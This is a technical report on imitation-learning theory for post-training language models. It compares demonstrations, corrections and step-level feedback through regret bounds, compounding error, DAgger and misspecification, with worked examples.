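# What Kind of Expert Feedback Oversight Must Supply for Sequence-Level Alignment

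## What can an overseer supply, and what would it mean for training to converge?

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. A second stage, post-training, turns it into an assistant or an agent. In that stage, a person, a group of people or another AI model guides how the model behaves. This report calls that guide the overseer and the model in training the learner. An overseer can show the learner good work, grade the learner's own work, or step in partway through and correct it. These options take very different amounts of effort, and they do not all lead the learner to the same behavior.

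Most of the theory for comparing kinds of expert feedback predates today's language models. It comes from imitation learning, the study of how a machine can learn a task from an expert who can perform it but could not easily write a program for it. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) counts ALVINN among the field's early successes. ALVINN was a neural network at Carnegie Mellon University that learned in the 1980s to drive a vehicle from images. Driving a car and writing an essay both consist of many choices in a row, and each choice changes the situation for the next.

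### Writing as a chain of decisions

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) frames this as a decision problem in the usual way. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. Each action adds its token to the end of the text, so the transition involves no chance. The reward is zero at every token except the last, when the finished response receives its whole score. The horizon, H, is the number of tokens the model chooses, which is in the thousands for a report of several thousand words.

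Agents fit the same description, but their state includes more. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025), software agents repair bugs in up to 80 turns. In each turn, the agent reasons, issues a command and reads the output. The state consists of the current files and everything the agent has read and written. One can count the horizon in turns or tokens.

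Ordinary supervised learning assumes that examples arrive independently from one fixed source, as when a program labels photographs and its labels do not affect which photograph comes next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) pointed out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that this assumption breaks when the learner's output affects what it sees next, as it does for a writer or an agent. A small error can carry the learner into a state that never appeared in the overseer's own work, where another error is more likely. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) describes how such errors compound. Lauffer and colleagues measured the drift by converting the agents' trajectories into numerical vectors, and found that the weaker model's states and the expert model's states moved further apart as a task went on. In one of their runs, the weaker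 model spent 29 turns failing to find a bug. The expert then took over, found it, and wrote and tested a patch. An expert working alone from the start would be very unlikely to leave a record of what to do after 29 wasted turns.

### Five ways of guiding a report

Suppose a model is drafting a long report on a town's drinking water, and the overseer is an experienced analyst.

An overseer can write the report herself and have the learner train on her text word by word, which is called a demonstration. She can instead let the learner write the whole report and give it a final judgment, such as 6 out of 10, which doesn't show where it lost the other four points. Or she can read two finished drafts and say which is better. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats this pairwise preference as a form of evaluation too, made against a reference instead of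 a scale. The preference ranks the two drafts but doesn't show how much better one is.

To give the other two signals, she must look at an unfinished draft. For a step-level value, she estimates the score the finished report would get if a candidate next paragraph were added and a specified writer, such as the analyst herself, completed the rest. For a correction, she takes page 12 as the learner left it, including any mistakes, and writes the sentence she would put next.

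*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) formally distinguishes demonstrations from corrections. A demonstration does not depend on any particular trajectory (one complete sequence of states and actions), while a correction takes an imperfect trajectory and returns a better one. In interactive imitation learning, where the overseer answers questions during training, "correction" has a narrower meaning: the overseer's own choice of action in a state that the learner reached. Such a correction does not indicate how serious the learner's error was. The analyst's replacement for a misplaced comma has the same form as her replacement for a false statement about lead levels.

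### What the signal contains, and whose states it covers

The names of training methods tend to conflate two choices, the source of the states (the partial texts the learner is trained on) and the source of the signal. Nie (2026) separates them in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, and Zhang (2026) makes much the same distinction in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*. For example, when a strong model gives its next-word probabilities along its own draft, the learner is imitating a fixed text. The same model, with the same knowledge, can instead give them along the learner's draft, where they work as corrections.

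The table follows Nie's classification. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. DAgger is an algorithm by Ross and colleagues based on corrections.

| Training method | Who produced the states | What the learner receives there |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (behaviour cloning) | The author of the demonstrations | The next word of the demonstration |
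| Offline distillation | The teacher model | The teacher's words or probabilities |
| On-policy distillation | The learner | The teacher's probabilities or continuations |
| Reinforcement learning | The learner | A reward |
| DAgger | The learner | The overseer's choice of action |

Demonstrations and corrections both consist of the overseer's actions, and differ only in that demonstrations cover states the overseer reaches, while corrections cover states the learner reaches. A score for the learner's finished draft also concerns the learner's states, but it rates the draft instead of showing what the overseer would have done. Training changes which states the learner visits, so feedback gathered on last month's drafts may not fit this month's.

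### Policies, values and regret

A policy π gives the probability of each next action in each state. A language model is a policy. A policy's total reward J(π) is the sum of rewards along a trajectory, averaged over the trajectories the policy produces. Many of the original papers use costs, where lower is better, and write T for the horizon, but all formulas here use rewards. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) caps the total reward of a trajectory at R, so that a longer task does not automatically allow a larger total reward.

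In a simplified version of the water report, the writer makes two choices. The writer first bases the report on either the water company's measurements or newspaper accounts, then draws either a cautious or a bold conclusion. A report based on measurements scores 10 with a cautious conclusion and 6 with a bold one. A report based on newspaper accounts scores 7 with a cautious conclusion and 1 with a bold one. The analyst always uses the measurements and concludes cautiously, so her J is 10. She would also conclude cautiously if someone handed her the newspaper draft. The learner uses the measurements 80% of the time and always concludes cautiously from them. The other 20% of the time it uses newspaper accounts and draws a bold conclusion in half of those cases. Its J is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 1) = 8.8.

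The value Q of an action is the total reward to expect if the writer takes that action now and a stated policy acts from then on. Q depends on that policy. Starting from newspapers has a Q of 7 if the analyst takes over afterwards and 4 if the learner carries on. The advantage of an action is its Q minus the average total reward from following the stated policy from the same state. Under the analyst's policy that average is 10, so starting from newspapers has an advantage of 7 − 10 = −3.

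Regret is the shortfall against a stated comparator. Against the analyst, the learner's regret is 10 − 8.8 = 1.2 points.

A model architecture can express only some policies, and these make up the learner's policy class. Realizability is the assumption that this class contains the overseer's policy. A small model that cannot follow the analyst's statistics may violate it. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) studies a different, often less strict requirement: the learner only has to be able to represent the overseer's values. If the analyst has arbitrary habits in choosing between two equally good phrasings, her policy includes those habits, but her values do not, because they are the same for both phrasings.

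### No-regret learning

Regret is also used in the theory of online learning, where an algorithm acts repeatedly without any assumption about where the data come from. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, introduces it with a guessing game. In each round, an adversary secretly picks a number between 0 and 1, the player guesses it, and the player's loss is the squared error. Because no strategy can guarantee good guesses against an adversary, the player's total loss is compared with that of the best single guess, chosen in hindsight and used in every round. The excess is the regret. Guessing the average of all past numbers keeps regret over T rounds below 4 + 4 ln T. After a thousand rounds, that is at most about 32, or 0.03 per round, and the bound per round approaches zero as T grows.

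In rewards, an algorithm that plays policies π₁, π₂, … from a class Π is no-regret if, whatever the sequence of payoffs,

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\sum_{i=1}^{N}u_i(\pi)-\sum_{i=1}^{N}u_i(\pi_i)\right]\longrightarrow 0 \quad\text{(or below)},$$

where $u_i(\pi)$ is what policy π would have earned in round i. Whether a given method achieves this depends on the payoffs. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, shows that always playing the past leader, the same idea that wins the guessing game, can fail completely when there are just two actions: on a suitable sequence it earns nothing while either fixed action earns about half the maximum. Randomising cures this. With ten actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the exponential-weights method, which picks actions with probabilities that grow with their past payoffs, has an expected regret of at most about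 0.03 per round after 10,000 rounds.

Ross and colleagues saw that training on the learner's own states has the same structure. Each round of training is a round of the game. The current policy generates the states, and the payoff of any policy in that round is how well it would do on those states. The payoffs change because the learner changes, so a guarantee that needs no fixed source of data is useful. However, the guarantee compares the learner with the best policy in the class on the states that came up, and if every policy in the class does badly there, a learner with no regret may do badly too. The guarantee also concerns an average over rounds, so the resulting theorems usually cover the best policy of the sequence, or one picked from it at random, and not necessarily the last.

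### Where the lost reward comes from

What connects step-by-step feedback to the score of a whole sequence is an identity known as the performance difference lemma. Viano and colleagues credit it to Howard's work of 1960 and to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. With E for the overseer and π for the learner, it reads

$$J(E)-J(\pi)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\;\mathbb{E}_{s_h\sim\pi}\Big[Q^{E}_h(s_h,E)-Q^{E}_h(s_h,\pi)\Big].$$

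The subscript $s_h\sim\pi$ means that the average is over the states the learner itself reaches at step h. The term in brackets is the value lost at that step, which is the value of acting as the overseer would minus the value of acting as the learner does, assuming in both cases that the overseer takes over immediately afterwards.

*Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015) gives a short proof in which the learner writes the first t steps and the overseer writes the rest. At t = 0 the result is the overseer's J, and at t = H it is the learner's. Increasing t by one changes a single decision, made in a state the learner has reached, and the overseer still completes the sequence. The resulting change in J is one term of the sum, so adding the changes from t = 0 to t = H gives the whole gap.

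In the water report, the learner's first choice loses 3 points when it turns to newspapers, which happens 20% of the time, so the average loss is 0.6 points. The second choice loses nothing after measurements. After newspapers, the analyst would get 7 points and the learner averages 4, a loss of 3. This also happens 20% of the time, so it adds another 0.6. The total is 1.2, the regret found earlier.

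If the analyst looks for lost value only along her own drafts, she still finds the 0.6 at the first choice. But she never sees a newspaper draft, so she misses the second 0.6 and her estimate is half the true value. Chang and colleagues also state a mirror image of the lemma that averages over the overseer's states but uses the learner's values. Turning to newspapers then loses 10 − 4 = 6 points, 20% of the time, and the total is again 1.2. The estimate is wrong when it combines the overseer's values with the overseer's states.

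The lemma applies directly to language models, and *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (2025) uses it for a model that writes code over several turns. It also implies that the ideal signal is the overseer's values for the available actions in the states that the learner reaches. This signal assigns no loss to a harmless disagreement and the full loss to a disastrous one. To measure it by brute force, the analyst would have to complete the report from every point of every draft, once for each candidate next word. Signals that are easier to collect leave out some of this information. Demonstrations omit both the learner's states and how much each choice matters. Corrections cover those states but still omit how much each choice matters. A score for the learner's finished draft reflects what happens when the learner, rather than the overseer, continues, and it combines all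 H choices into one number. The practical question is therefore how much of the ideal signal each goal requires.

### Four targets

In this literature, saying that training converges usually means that the learner's performance, J, approaches some benchmark as rounds or examples accumulate, even if the model's weights keep changing. Sometimes a fixed gap remains that more training does not remove.

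The most common benchmark is the overseer's own performance. Foster and colleagues aim for small regret relative to an expert, and stress that they do not assume the expert is optimal. Chang and colleagues find this target unsatisfying when the overseer is poor. They give the example of a website that already uses a set of rules to choose its layout. A model that does almost as well as those rules is useless, because the owner can keep using the rules.

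Where realizability fails, the learner may be unable to match the overseer, and the natural benchmark becomes the best policy in the learner's class. A learner can fall short of that benchmark even with good feedback. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, imagine a driver who can reach a goal by a short, narrow road between cliffs or by a longer, safe one. The expert can drive the narrow road without trouble. No policy in the learner's class can stay on it, though some could manage the safe road. The expert's values favour the narrow road because they are calculated as if the expert will drive the rest of the way, so a learner that follows them at the junction takes that road and eventually goes over the edge. The lemma still holds in this case. Summed over a whole drive, the safe road loses less value than the narrow one, but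 the algorithm minimises the loss at each state it has collected, and at the junction alone the narrow road has the lower loss.

A third target is a locally optimal policy, which Chang and colleagues define as one that no single changed decision would improve. This definition does not refer to the overseer, so a learner that meets it may have surpassed a bad one. But a locally optimal policy can still be worse than the best policy. Suppose a report scores 10 if it is written entirely for engineers, 8 if it is written entirely for lay readers, and 3 if it mixes the two. A learner that always writes for lay readers cannot gain by changing only the opening or only the body, so it stays at 8. Reaching a local optimum can also be slow. Chang and colleagues construct problems in which any method that changes one decision at a time needs a number of updates that grows like 2^H, which passes a billion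 at H = 30. That is a worst case, and their construction does not carry over to tasks where the loss is the number of wrong positions.

The last target is the optimum, the highest J that any policy could achieve. If the overseer is optimal and the learner's class contains the overseer's policy, then the overseer's performance, the best performance in the class and the optimum are equal, though a local optimum can still be lower. This is the case for the analyst in the two-choice example, who scores 10 out of 10. If she scored 7, a learner that matched her exactly would have no regret against her but would still score three points below the best possible report.

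## How far do demonstrations alone take a learner?

Behaviour cloning, or supervised fine-tuning for language models, uses only demonstrations. The analyst never has to read the learner's drafts, but the learner gets no examples of what to do after its own mistakes.

### How one error becomes many

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a regret bound for this method that grows with the square of the horizon. The derivation assumes that the overseer is deterministic, meaning she always makes the same choice in the same state, and that the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. Let ε_h be the probability that the learner disagrees with her at step h in the states she reaches, and let ε be the average of ε_h over the H steps.

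If the learner and the overseer start in the same state and face the same luck, their trajectories coincide until the learner first disagrees. The chance that this happens at step h is at most ε_h. After that, the learner may be in states that the training data never covered, and in the worst case it loses everything still to be earned, which is at most H − h + 1. Therefore

$$J(E)-J(\pi)\;\le\;\sum_{h=1}^{H}\varepsilon_h\,(H-h+1)\;\le\;H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\varepsilon_h\;=\;H^2\varepsilon .$$

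One factor of H comes from the number of chances to go wrong, and the other from how much can be lost each time.

Suppose a learner has a 1% chance of erring at each step in the overseer's states, and its first error takes it out of those states, after which it errs at every step. If its errors were independent, it would average one error per trajectory of H = 100 steps. Instead, the chance of an error at step h is the chance that the first error has happened by then, which is 1 − 0.99^h. Summed over 100 steps, this gives about 37 expected errors. Growth is close to quadratic at shorter lengths, with 0.53 expected errors over 10 steps and 1.97 over 20, nearly four times as many.

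Errors can compound even when the learner is not this bad. Ross and colleagues quote a formula by Kääriäinen (2006) for a sequence-prediction task, which gives about 29 mistakes with the same numbers. The formula matches a learner whose second slip cancels its first, so it keeps switching between right and wrong.

Today's language models show a milder form of the same problem. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models became more likely to err after seeing their own errors from earlier turns, and larger models were no less susceptible. However, Qwen3 models that reason before answering had stable accuracy at turn 100, whatever the share of errors in their history. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports that when 15% of the earlier statements in a long answer were wrong, only about half of the later ones were correct.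 Hard questions could explain some of that correlation, since they produce errors early and late, but the researchers also changed the correctness of the answer so far and still found an effect on what followed. Neither result isolates the effect of behaviour cloning, since most current models have also had other kinds of training.

### Longer demonstrations also expose more errors

The quadratic bound takes the error rate as given. Foster, Block and Misra asked how many demonstrations the learner needs, which leads to a different conclusion.

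If a policy disagrees with the overseer in 1% of her states, independently at each of 100 steps, each of her demonstrations has a 63% chance of containing a disagreement. The chance that the policy agrees with her throughout ten demonstrations is about 1 in 23,000, so a learner that has to reproduce all ten will almost certainly reject it. A longer sequence makes an early error more harmful, but it also makes the training data more likely to rule out a policy that makes such errors.

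A counting argument turns this into a guarantee. Suppose the learner's class Π consists of a million deterministic policies, one of them the overseer's, and the learner picks any policy that reproduces all n demonstrations. A policy that departs from the overseer somewhere in more than 1% of reports survives n demonstrations with probability below 0.99^n. With n = 1,700, the chance that even one such policy in the million survives is under 5%. A departure can cost at most R, the cap on a trajectory's total reward, so the regret is at most 1% of R. The length of the reports never enters the calculation. Foster and colleagues' general result for a deterministic overseer has the same form. With probability at least 1 − δ,

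$$J(E)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;R\,\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where the symbol ≲ hides a constant. If every step can earn a point, R equals H and the regret still grows with length, but linearly and not quadratically.

The theorem also covers learners that choose at random, and for these the proof uses the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the learner gave to the overseer's actual choice. Adding the log losses of all the words in a report gives the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole report. Minimising next-word log loss is therefore maximum likelihood over entire trajectories, and a standard result in statistics then limits how far the learner's distribution over trajectories can be from the overseer's. The distance is the squared Hellinger distance,

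$$D_H^2(P,Q)=\int\big(\sqrt{dP}-\sqrt{dQ}\,\big)^2,$$

which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that never overlap. As Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the bound, this distance is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n, again with no H. A deterministic overseer never departs from her own choices. If the learner departs from them with probability ρ, that alone puts the two distributions at least ρ apart, so ρ is no larger than the squared distance, and the regret is no larger than R times ρ.

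Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions, no method can do better than order R/n in the worst case, even if the learner can question the overseer while it works. Suppose one prompt in n concerns a radioactive contaminant, and the overseer could respond to it in either of two ways, with nothing else in her work revealing which. After n prompts, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that this one has never come up. Interaction doesn't help here, because the learner cannot choose its prompts. If it hasn't seen this one, it has to guess, and it can lose R if it guesses wrong. Foster and colleagues do give examples with more structure in which interaction helps.

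They tested the theory on four tasks: Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot; Beamrider, an Atari game; Car, a simple driving task; and Dyck, in which a model must correctly close a string of brackets. For each task, they trained an expert, recorded its trajectories, and trained an imitator on varying numbers of them at varying horizons. Regret depended little on the horizon H in the control tasks but grew with H on Dyck. This is compatible with the theorem because length can still matter through log |Π|. Closing a longer string correctly means keeping track of more open brackets, so the policy the imitator must learn can become more complex.

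### The assumptions behind the result

Language models and human writers are both stochastic. For a stochastic overseer, the guarantee weakens to order R√(log|Π|/n). In the example with a million policies, 1,700 demonstrations now guarantee only that regret is below about 14% of R, and reaching 1% takes about 336,000. The guarantee is weaker because a single disagreement no longer rules a policy out. If the analyst opens half of her reports with a summary, it takes on the order of 10,000 reports to distinguish her from someone who does so 51% of the time. The guarantee covers every possible reward, including those for which this one-point difference matters, though often it won't.

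The result also depends on using the same model at every step. If the learner has a separate model for each of H steps, each from its own class Π₀, then log |Π| is H log |Π₀| and the bound depends on the horizon again. With one point available per step, the bound grows quadratically in H, and *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) cites a proof that a rate of H²/n is tight when the policy is a table of states and actions. Language models avoid this because a transformer applies the same weights at every position.

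Language models also avoid a problem that affects robots, because tokens come from a finite list. When actions are continuous, as joint angles are, a learner almost never reproduces a deterministic expert's action exactly, and the log loss stops being useful. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a result by Simchowitz and colleagues that errors in such settings can compound exponentially, whatever learning procedure is applied to the demonstrations.

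The size of the policy class is harder to ignore. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters can encode so many policies that log |Π| is about 11 billion, which makes the bound uninformative for any realistic number of demonstrations. Fine-tuning works with far fewer demonstrations than the bound requires, presumably because pretraining has already made most of those policies very unlikely. The theorem is therefore a better guide to how regret changes with length than to how many reports the analyst should write.

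Learning from demonstrations can fail when the policy class is large, even if the standard of quality is simple. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) gives an example with only two possible grading rules. Under the strict rule, 0 is the only right answer to any prompt, while under the lenient rule both 0 and 1 are right. The demonstrator always answers 0. A policy that answers 0 to every prompt in the training data and 1 to every other prompt fits the demonstrations perfectly, so maximum likelihood can select it. This policy is optimal under the lenient rule but wrong on every new prompt under the strict one.

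### When the learner cannot copy the overseer

Everything so far relies on realizability. Rohatgi and colleagues studied its failure, called misspecification, and asked how close the learner gets to the best policy it can represent. They looked for guarantees of the form

$$D_H^2\big(P^{\hat\pi},P^{E}\big)\;\le\;C\cdot\min_{\pi\in\Pi}D_H^2\big(P^{\pi},P^{E}\big)+\text{(an error that vanishes as } n \text{ grows)}.$$

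The factor C measures how much the error grows when an imperfect selection method chooses from an imperfect policy class. More data does not reduce C. For the log loss, C can provably be of order H, even when every policy in the class gives reasonable probabilities to everything the overseer does.

For example, suppose reports are 1,000 tokens long, the analyst is deterministic, and the learner can represent only two policies. Policy A copies her perfectly except on an unusual kind of request that makes up one prompt in a thousand, where it gives each of her tokens a probability of only 37%. Policy B gives each of her tokens a probability of 99.91% on every prompt. On the unusual requests, A has a log loss of about 1 per token, or 1,000 per report, which averages to 1 per report over all prompts. B has a log loss of 0.0009 per token, or 0.9 per report. With enough demonstrations, training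 therefore selects B, even though B makes at least one error in 59% of its reports and A does so in only one report in 1,000.

The problem is that A's log loss keeps accumulating over a report even after A has failed to match it. In the extreme case, a policy that gives zero probability to a single token the analyst writes has infinite log loss, however good it is otherwise.

In principle, the same demonstrations contain enough information to choose A. Rohatgi and colleagues adapted the ρ-estimator, a method from statistics that compares two policies by the ratio of the probabilities they give to a whole demonstration. It passes that ratio through a function that stays between −1 and 1, which limits each report's influence on the choice, so the rare prompts can no longer outweigh the other 999. This reduces C to a constant that does not depend on H. But the method must search for the policy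 that does best against its strongest rival in the whole class, using products of H ratios, which is impractical for a neural network.

A better next-token loss may not achieve the same thing. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that C must be at least of order H, even with unlimited data, for a broad family of methods that fit the policy one step at a time. When each step has its own model, this family includes any loss that is a sum over steps. It also includes some interactive algorithms. The proof is less decisive than the one for the log loss because it relies on a class in which steps share no parameters and the best policy differs from the overseer by only 2^−H, which is negligible for any long sequence. It leaves open whether every token-by-token method must amplify a mismatch of realistic size.

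Rohatgi and colleagues then asked whether an entirely different algorithm could be both accurate and fast. They studied a simplified language model that computes next-token probabilities from a weighted sum of fixed features. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, they showed that no polynomial-time algorithm for this model can reduce C to a constant, or even to some slowly growing functions of H. The assumption is that it is hard to recover a hidden parity rule (whether a certain subset of bits has an odd or even sum) from examples when some of the answers are wrong. The result does not rule out a factor such as √H. It also does not apply if the learner can see the overseer's probabilities as well as her words, as it can when the overseer is another model.

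A learner can use more computation to improve accuracy by learning the sequence in blocks of K tokens. This reduces the factor from order H to order H/K, so blocks of 10 in a 1,000-token report would reduce it from order 1,000 to order 100. But the data and computing time needed rise steeply with K, and Rohatgi and colleagues proved the result only for a vocabulary of two tokens.

Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, object that the factor of H comes from the chosen distance. They measure error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between whole-sequence distributions, which log loss minimises when data are unlimited. By that measure, C can be arbitrarily close to 1, and the horizon appears only in the error that shrinks with more data. Both results are correct. In the example above, B is the better policy in KL divergence, at 0.9 against 1.

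But the KL guarantee is much less informative about the score of the reports, which is what the overseer cares about. Xu and colleagues convert it into a guarantee on reward through Pinsker's inequality, which here allows a regret of up to 67% of R, although Policy A's regret is at most 0.1% of R. When a learner fails badly in a few cases and matches the overseer elsewhere, the Hellinger distance is a better guide to its regret.

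### When supervised fine-tuning is enough

Experiments also point to misspecification as the main weakness of demonstrations. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, trained simulated walkers, dogs and humanoids to imitate experts that saw the exact physical state. The learners saw only the last three observations, so they could not always identify the state or fully copy the expert. As the horizon increased from 50 to 450 steps, the regret of behaviour cloning grew strongly, even after the researchers scaled rewards so that longer tasks were not worth more. Foster and colleagues had found little growth on similar tasks with learners that could represent the expert. Song and colleagues conclude that misspecification may be a more fundamental source of compounding error than a shortage of data. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two papers used different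 set-ups.

Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, compared the two conditions in language models. They used Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and DeepScaleR. To guarantee realizability, they created the expert by training a base model with reinforcement learning, then trained a fresh copy of the same base model on the expert's solutions. Supervised fine-tuning matched the expert on all three tasks. On-policy distillation, in which the expert scores the learner's own writing, was neither more accurate nor faster.

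Fine-tuning worked less well when the demonstrations came from outside the learner's model family. On GSM8K, they came from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a far larger model that solves over 95% of the problems. On Countdown, they were ready-made correct solutions. In both cases, the learner remained well short of the expert. Fine-tuning also damaged the learner's existing abilities more, and on Countdown the learner did worse on unfamiliar versions of the puzzle.

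Zhang and colleagues argue that misspecification can cause this kind of failure even when H is 1 and errors cannot compound along a sequence. A strong expert may solve a problem in a few compressed steps that the learner cannot reproduce, and rarely demonstrate the longer solution that the learner could have mastered. However, the expert in the experiment, made from the learner's own base model, is also likely to write much like the learner. Part of the advantage could come from that similarity and not from realizability.

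Supervised fine-tuning alone is therefore a reasonable choice when the overseer is the same kind of model as the learner, works from the same information, and supplies enough clean demonstrations. (*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) deals with noisy ones.) Language models already meet several of the theorem's conditions because they choose from a finite set of tokens, reuse the same weights at each step, train with the log loss, and usually receive a score with a fixed maximum. Randomness in the overseer's choices slows learning, but more demonstrations can make up for it.

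Realizability is the condition a real model is most likely to violate, and more demonstrations do not fix the violation. A small model may lack the capacity to imitate a large one. A human overseer often draws on information that the learner never receives. For example, the analyst may base a paragraph of her report on a phone call to the water company that is not in the prompt. A learner trained on her report then practices writing such paragraphs without having the facts behind them.

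## What do corrections on the learner's own states add?

Corrections let the learner practice continuing from its own mistakes, which demonstrations do not. The standard procedure for collecting corrections is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues built around ordinary supervised learning.

### How DAgger works

With the analyst as overseer, the procedure runs as follows.

1. The analyst writes some reports, and the learner trains on them, as in behaviour cloning.
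2. The learner writes new drafts on its own.
3. At every point of every draft, the analyst records the choice she would have made there.
4. These pairs of state and choice join all the pairs from earlier rounds.
5. The learner trains again on the whole collection and returns to step 2.

After N rounds, the trainer keeps the version that does best on a validation test. The analyst's choices in step 3 do not change the draft, which continues with the learner's own words, so she may have to advise on page 12 of a report she would have abandoned on page 2.

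Training on the pooled data chooses the policy that would have done best over all the rounds so far. This strategy, called follow-the-leader, can fail badly in a game with two actions. But it is a no-regret method when the loss is strongly convex (curving upwards everywhere, as squared error does), which Ross and colleagues assume. Any other no-regret method would also work.

The overseer can also take some of the steps during data collection. In round i, she takes each step with probability β_i and the learner takes it otherwise, with β_i shrinking towards zero over the rounds. Early learners make mistakes that lead to states a better learner would never visit, and a few steps by the overseer keep the drafts closer to the states that will matter in later rounds.

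### The guarantee and what it demands

In each round, a policy's loss is the rate at which it disagrees with the overseer in the states that the current learner reached. (In practice the loss is a smooth substitute that is never smaller than this rate.) The current learner's loss is therefore its error on its own states, which behaviour cloning leaves uncontrolled. If the training method has no regret, then

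$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi_i)\;\le\;\varepsilon+\gamma_N ,$$

where ε is the loss of the best single policy over the states from all rounds, and γ_N is the average regret, which approaches zero. At least one policy in the sequence must do as well as the average, so at least one has an error of about ε on its own states.

The performance difference lemma converts that error into reward. Each term of the lemma is zero where the learner agrees with the overseer. Where it disagrees, the loss is at most the recoverability μ, which Foster and colleagues define as

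$$\mu=\max_{s,a,h}\Big[Q^{E}_h(s,E)-Q^{E}_h(s,a)\Big]_+ .$$

This is the most that one wrong action can cost if the overseer takes over immediately afterwards. Adding up H steps gives

$$J(E)-J(\pi)\;\le\;\mu H\varepsilon .$$

In the two-choice water report, the single mistake that loses the most points is drawing a bold conclusion from newspaper accounts. It scores 1 where the analyst would have scored 7, so μ is 6. The learner disagrees with the analyst in 20% of first choices and 10% of second choices, an average of 15%. The bound on regret is 6 × 2 × 0.15 = 1.8 points, and the true regret was 1.2.

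In the 100-step example, a cloned learner with a 1% error rate on the overseer's states averaged 37 errors because it hadn't learned what to do after the first one. Suppose corrections lower its error rate to 1% in all the states it reaches, and each error loses one point. With μ = 1, the regret is then at most 1 × 100 × 0.01 = 1 point.

Now suppose that one error, like driving off a cliff, ends the task and forfeits every remaining point. Then μ equals H, so μHε is H²ε, the same as for cloning. The actual loss is also the same, because the overseer cannot teach the learner to recover from a fatal error. A learner with a 1% chance of a fatal error at each step loses about 37 of its 100 points on average, just as the cloned learner did.

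Recoverability depends on both the task and the overseer. Ross and colleagues note that μ stays small if the overseer can return within a few steps to the kind of state she would have been in anyway. A language model cannot delete a token, but in a long chain of reasoning it can write that the last step was wrong and redo it, so μ may be small there. It is much larger when an agent emails a false warning to every household in town.

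The error ε is small only if some policy in the learner's class agrees with the overseer on both good drafts and the poor drafts of early rounds. Otherwise, the remaining error stays in the bound no matter how many rounds follow. The theorem also requires on the order of μH rounds, up to logarithmic factors, even with unlimited drafts in each round.

### The original experiments

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and a handwriting task. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a person supplied the correct joystick position for each image, and the learner chose a steering angle five times a second from a shrunken image of the screen. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled states. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps, because the person's laps were very similar and showed little about how to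 recover from errors. With SMILe, an earlier interactive method that randomly mixes policies from different rounds, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell after 5 rounds, and never after 15. DAgger needed far fewer rounds than the theory suggests for a task of this length.

In Super Mario Bros., the overseer was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. The average stage was about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. Mario travelled an average of 2,980 units after plain DAgger, and 3,030 when the planner also took half the actions in the second round, a quarter in the third, and so on. Cloning levelled off at a much shorter distance. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so its demonstrations never showed Mario standing right against one, and the cloned learner often got stuck there.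 The learner also got stuck under DAgger, but the planner then labelled those states.

The handwriting task was to read about 6,600 words letter by letter, using the previous letter as a clue. Predicting each letter separately gave 82% accuracy. Training with the correct previous letter raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger, which trained with the learner's own previous guess, raised it to 85.5%. The gain is modest, as one would expect when only a small part of the input depends on the learner's earlier output.

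All three learners were linear models. A linear model of a small image very probably cannot represent a human driver's policy, and the Mario learner also saw less than its overseer. The comparisons therefore mix the effects of unfamiliar states and misspecification, so they cannot show whether corrections help a learner that can copy the overseer.

### Counting corrections instead of trajectories

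The horizon-free theorem for behaviour cloning bounds the regret from cloning n demonstrations by a deterministic overseer at order R log|Π|/n. Foster and colleagues give a bound of order μH log|Π|/n for DAgger when the overseer corrects n whole trajectories, where μ is the most reward a single mistake can lose. If each step can earn one point, R equals H, so DAgger's bound is better only when μ is below 1. Foster and colleagues' lower bound applies to interactive methods too, even when μ = 1.

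They did find an exception when the learner has a separate model for every step. In that case, corrections replace the factor R in the bound with μ. With 100 points at stake and μ = 1, this improves the bound a hundredfold. But a transformer uses the same weights at every step, as do nearly all the models in experimental work on imitation.

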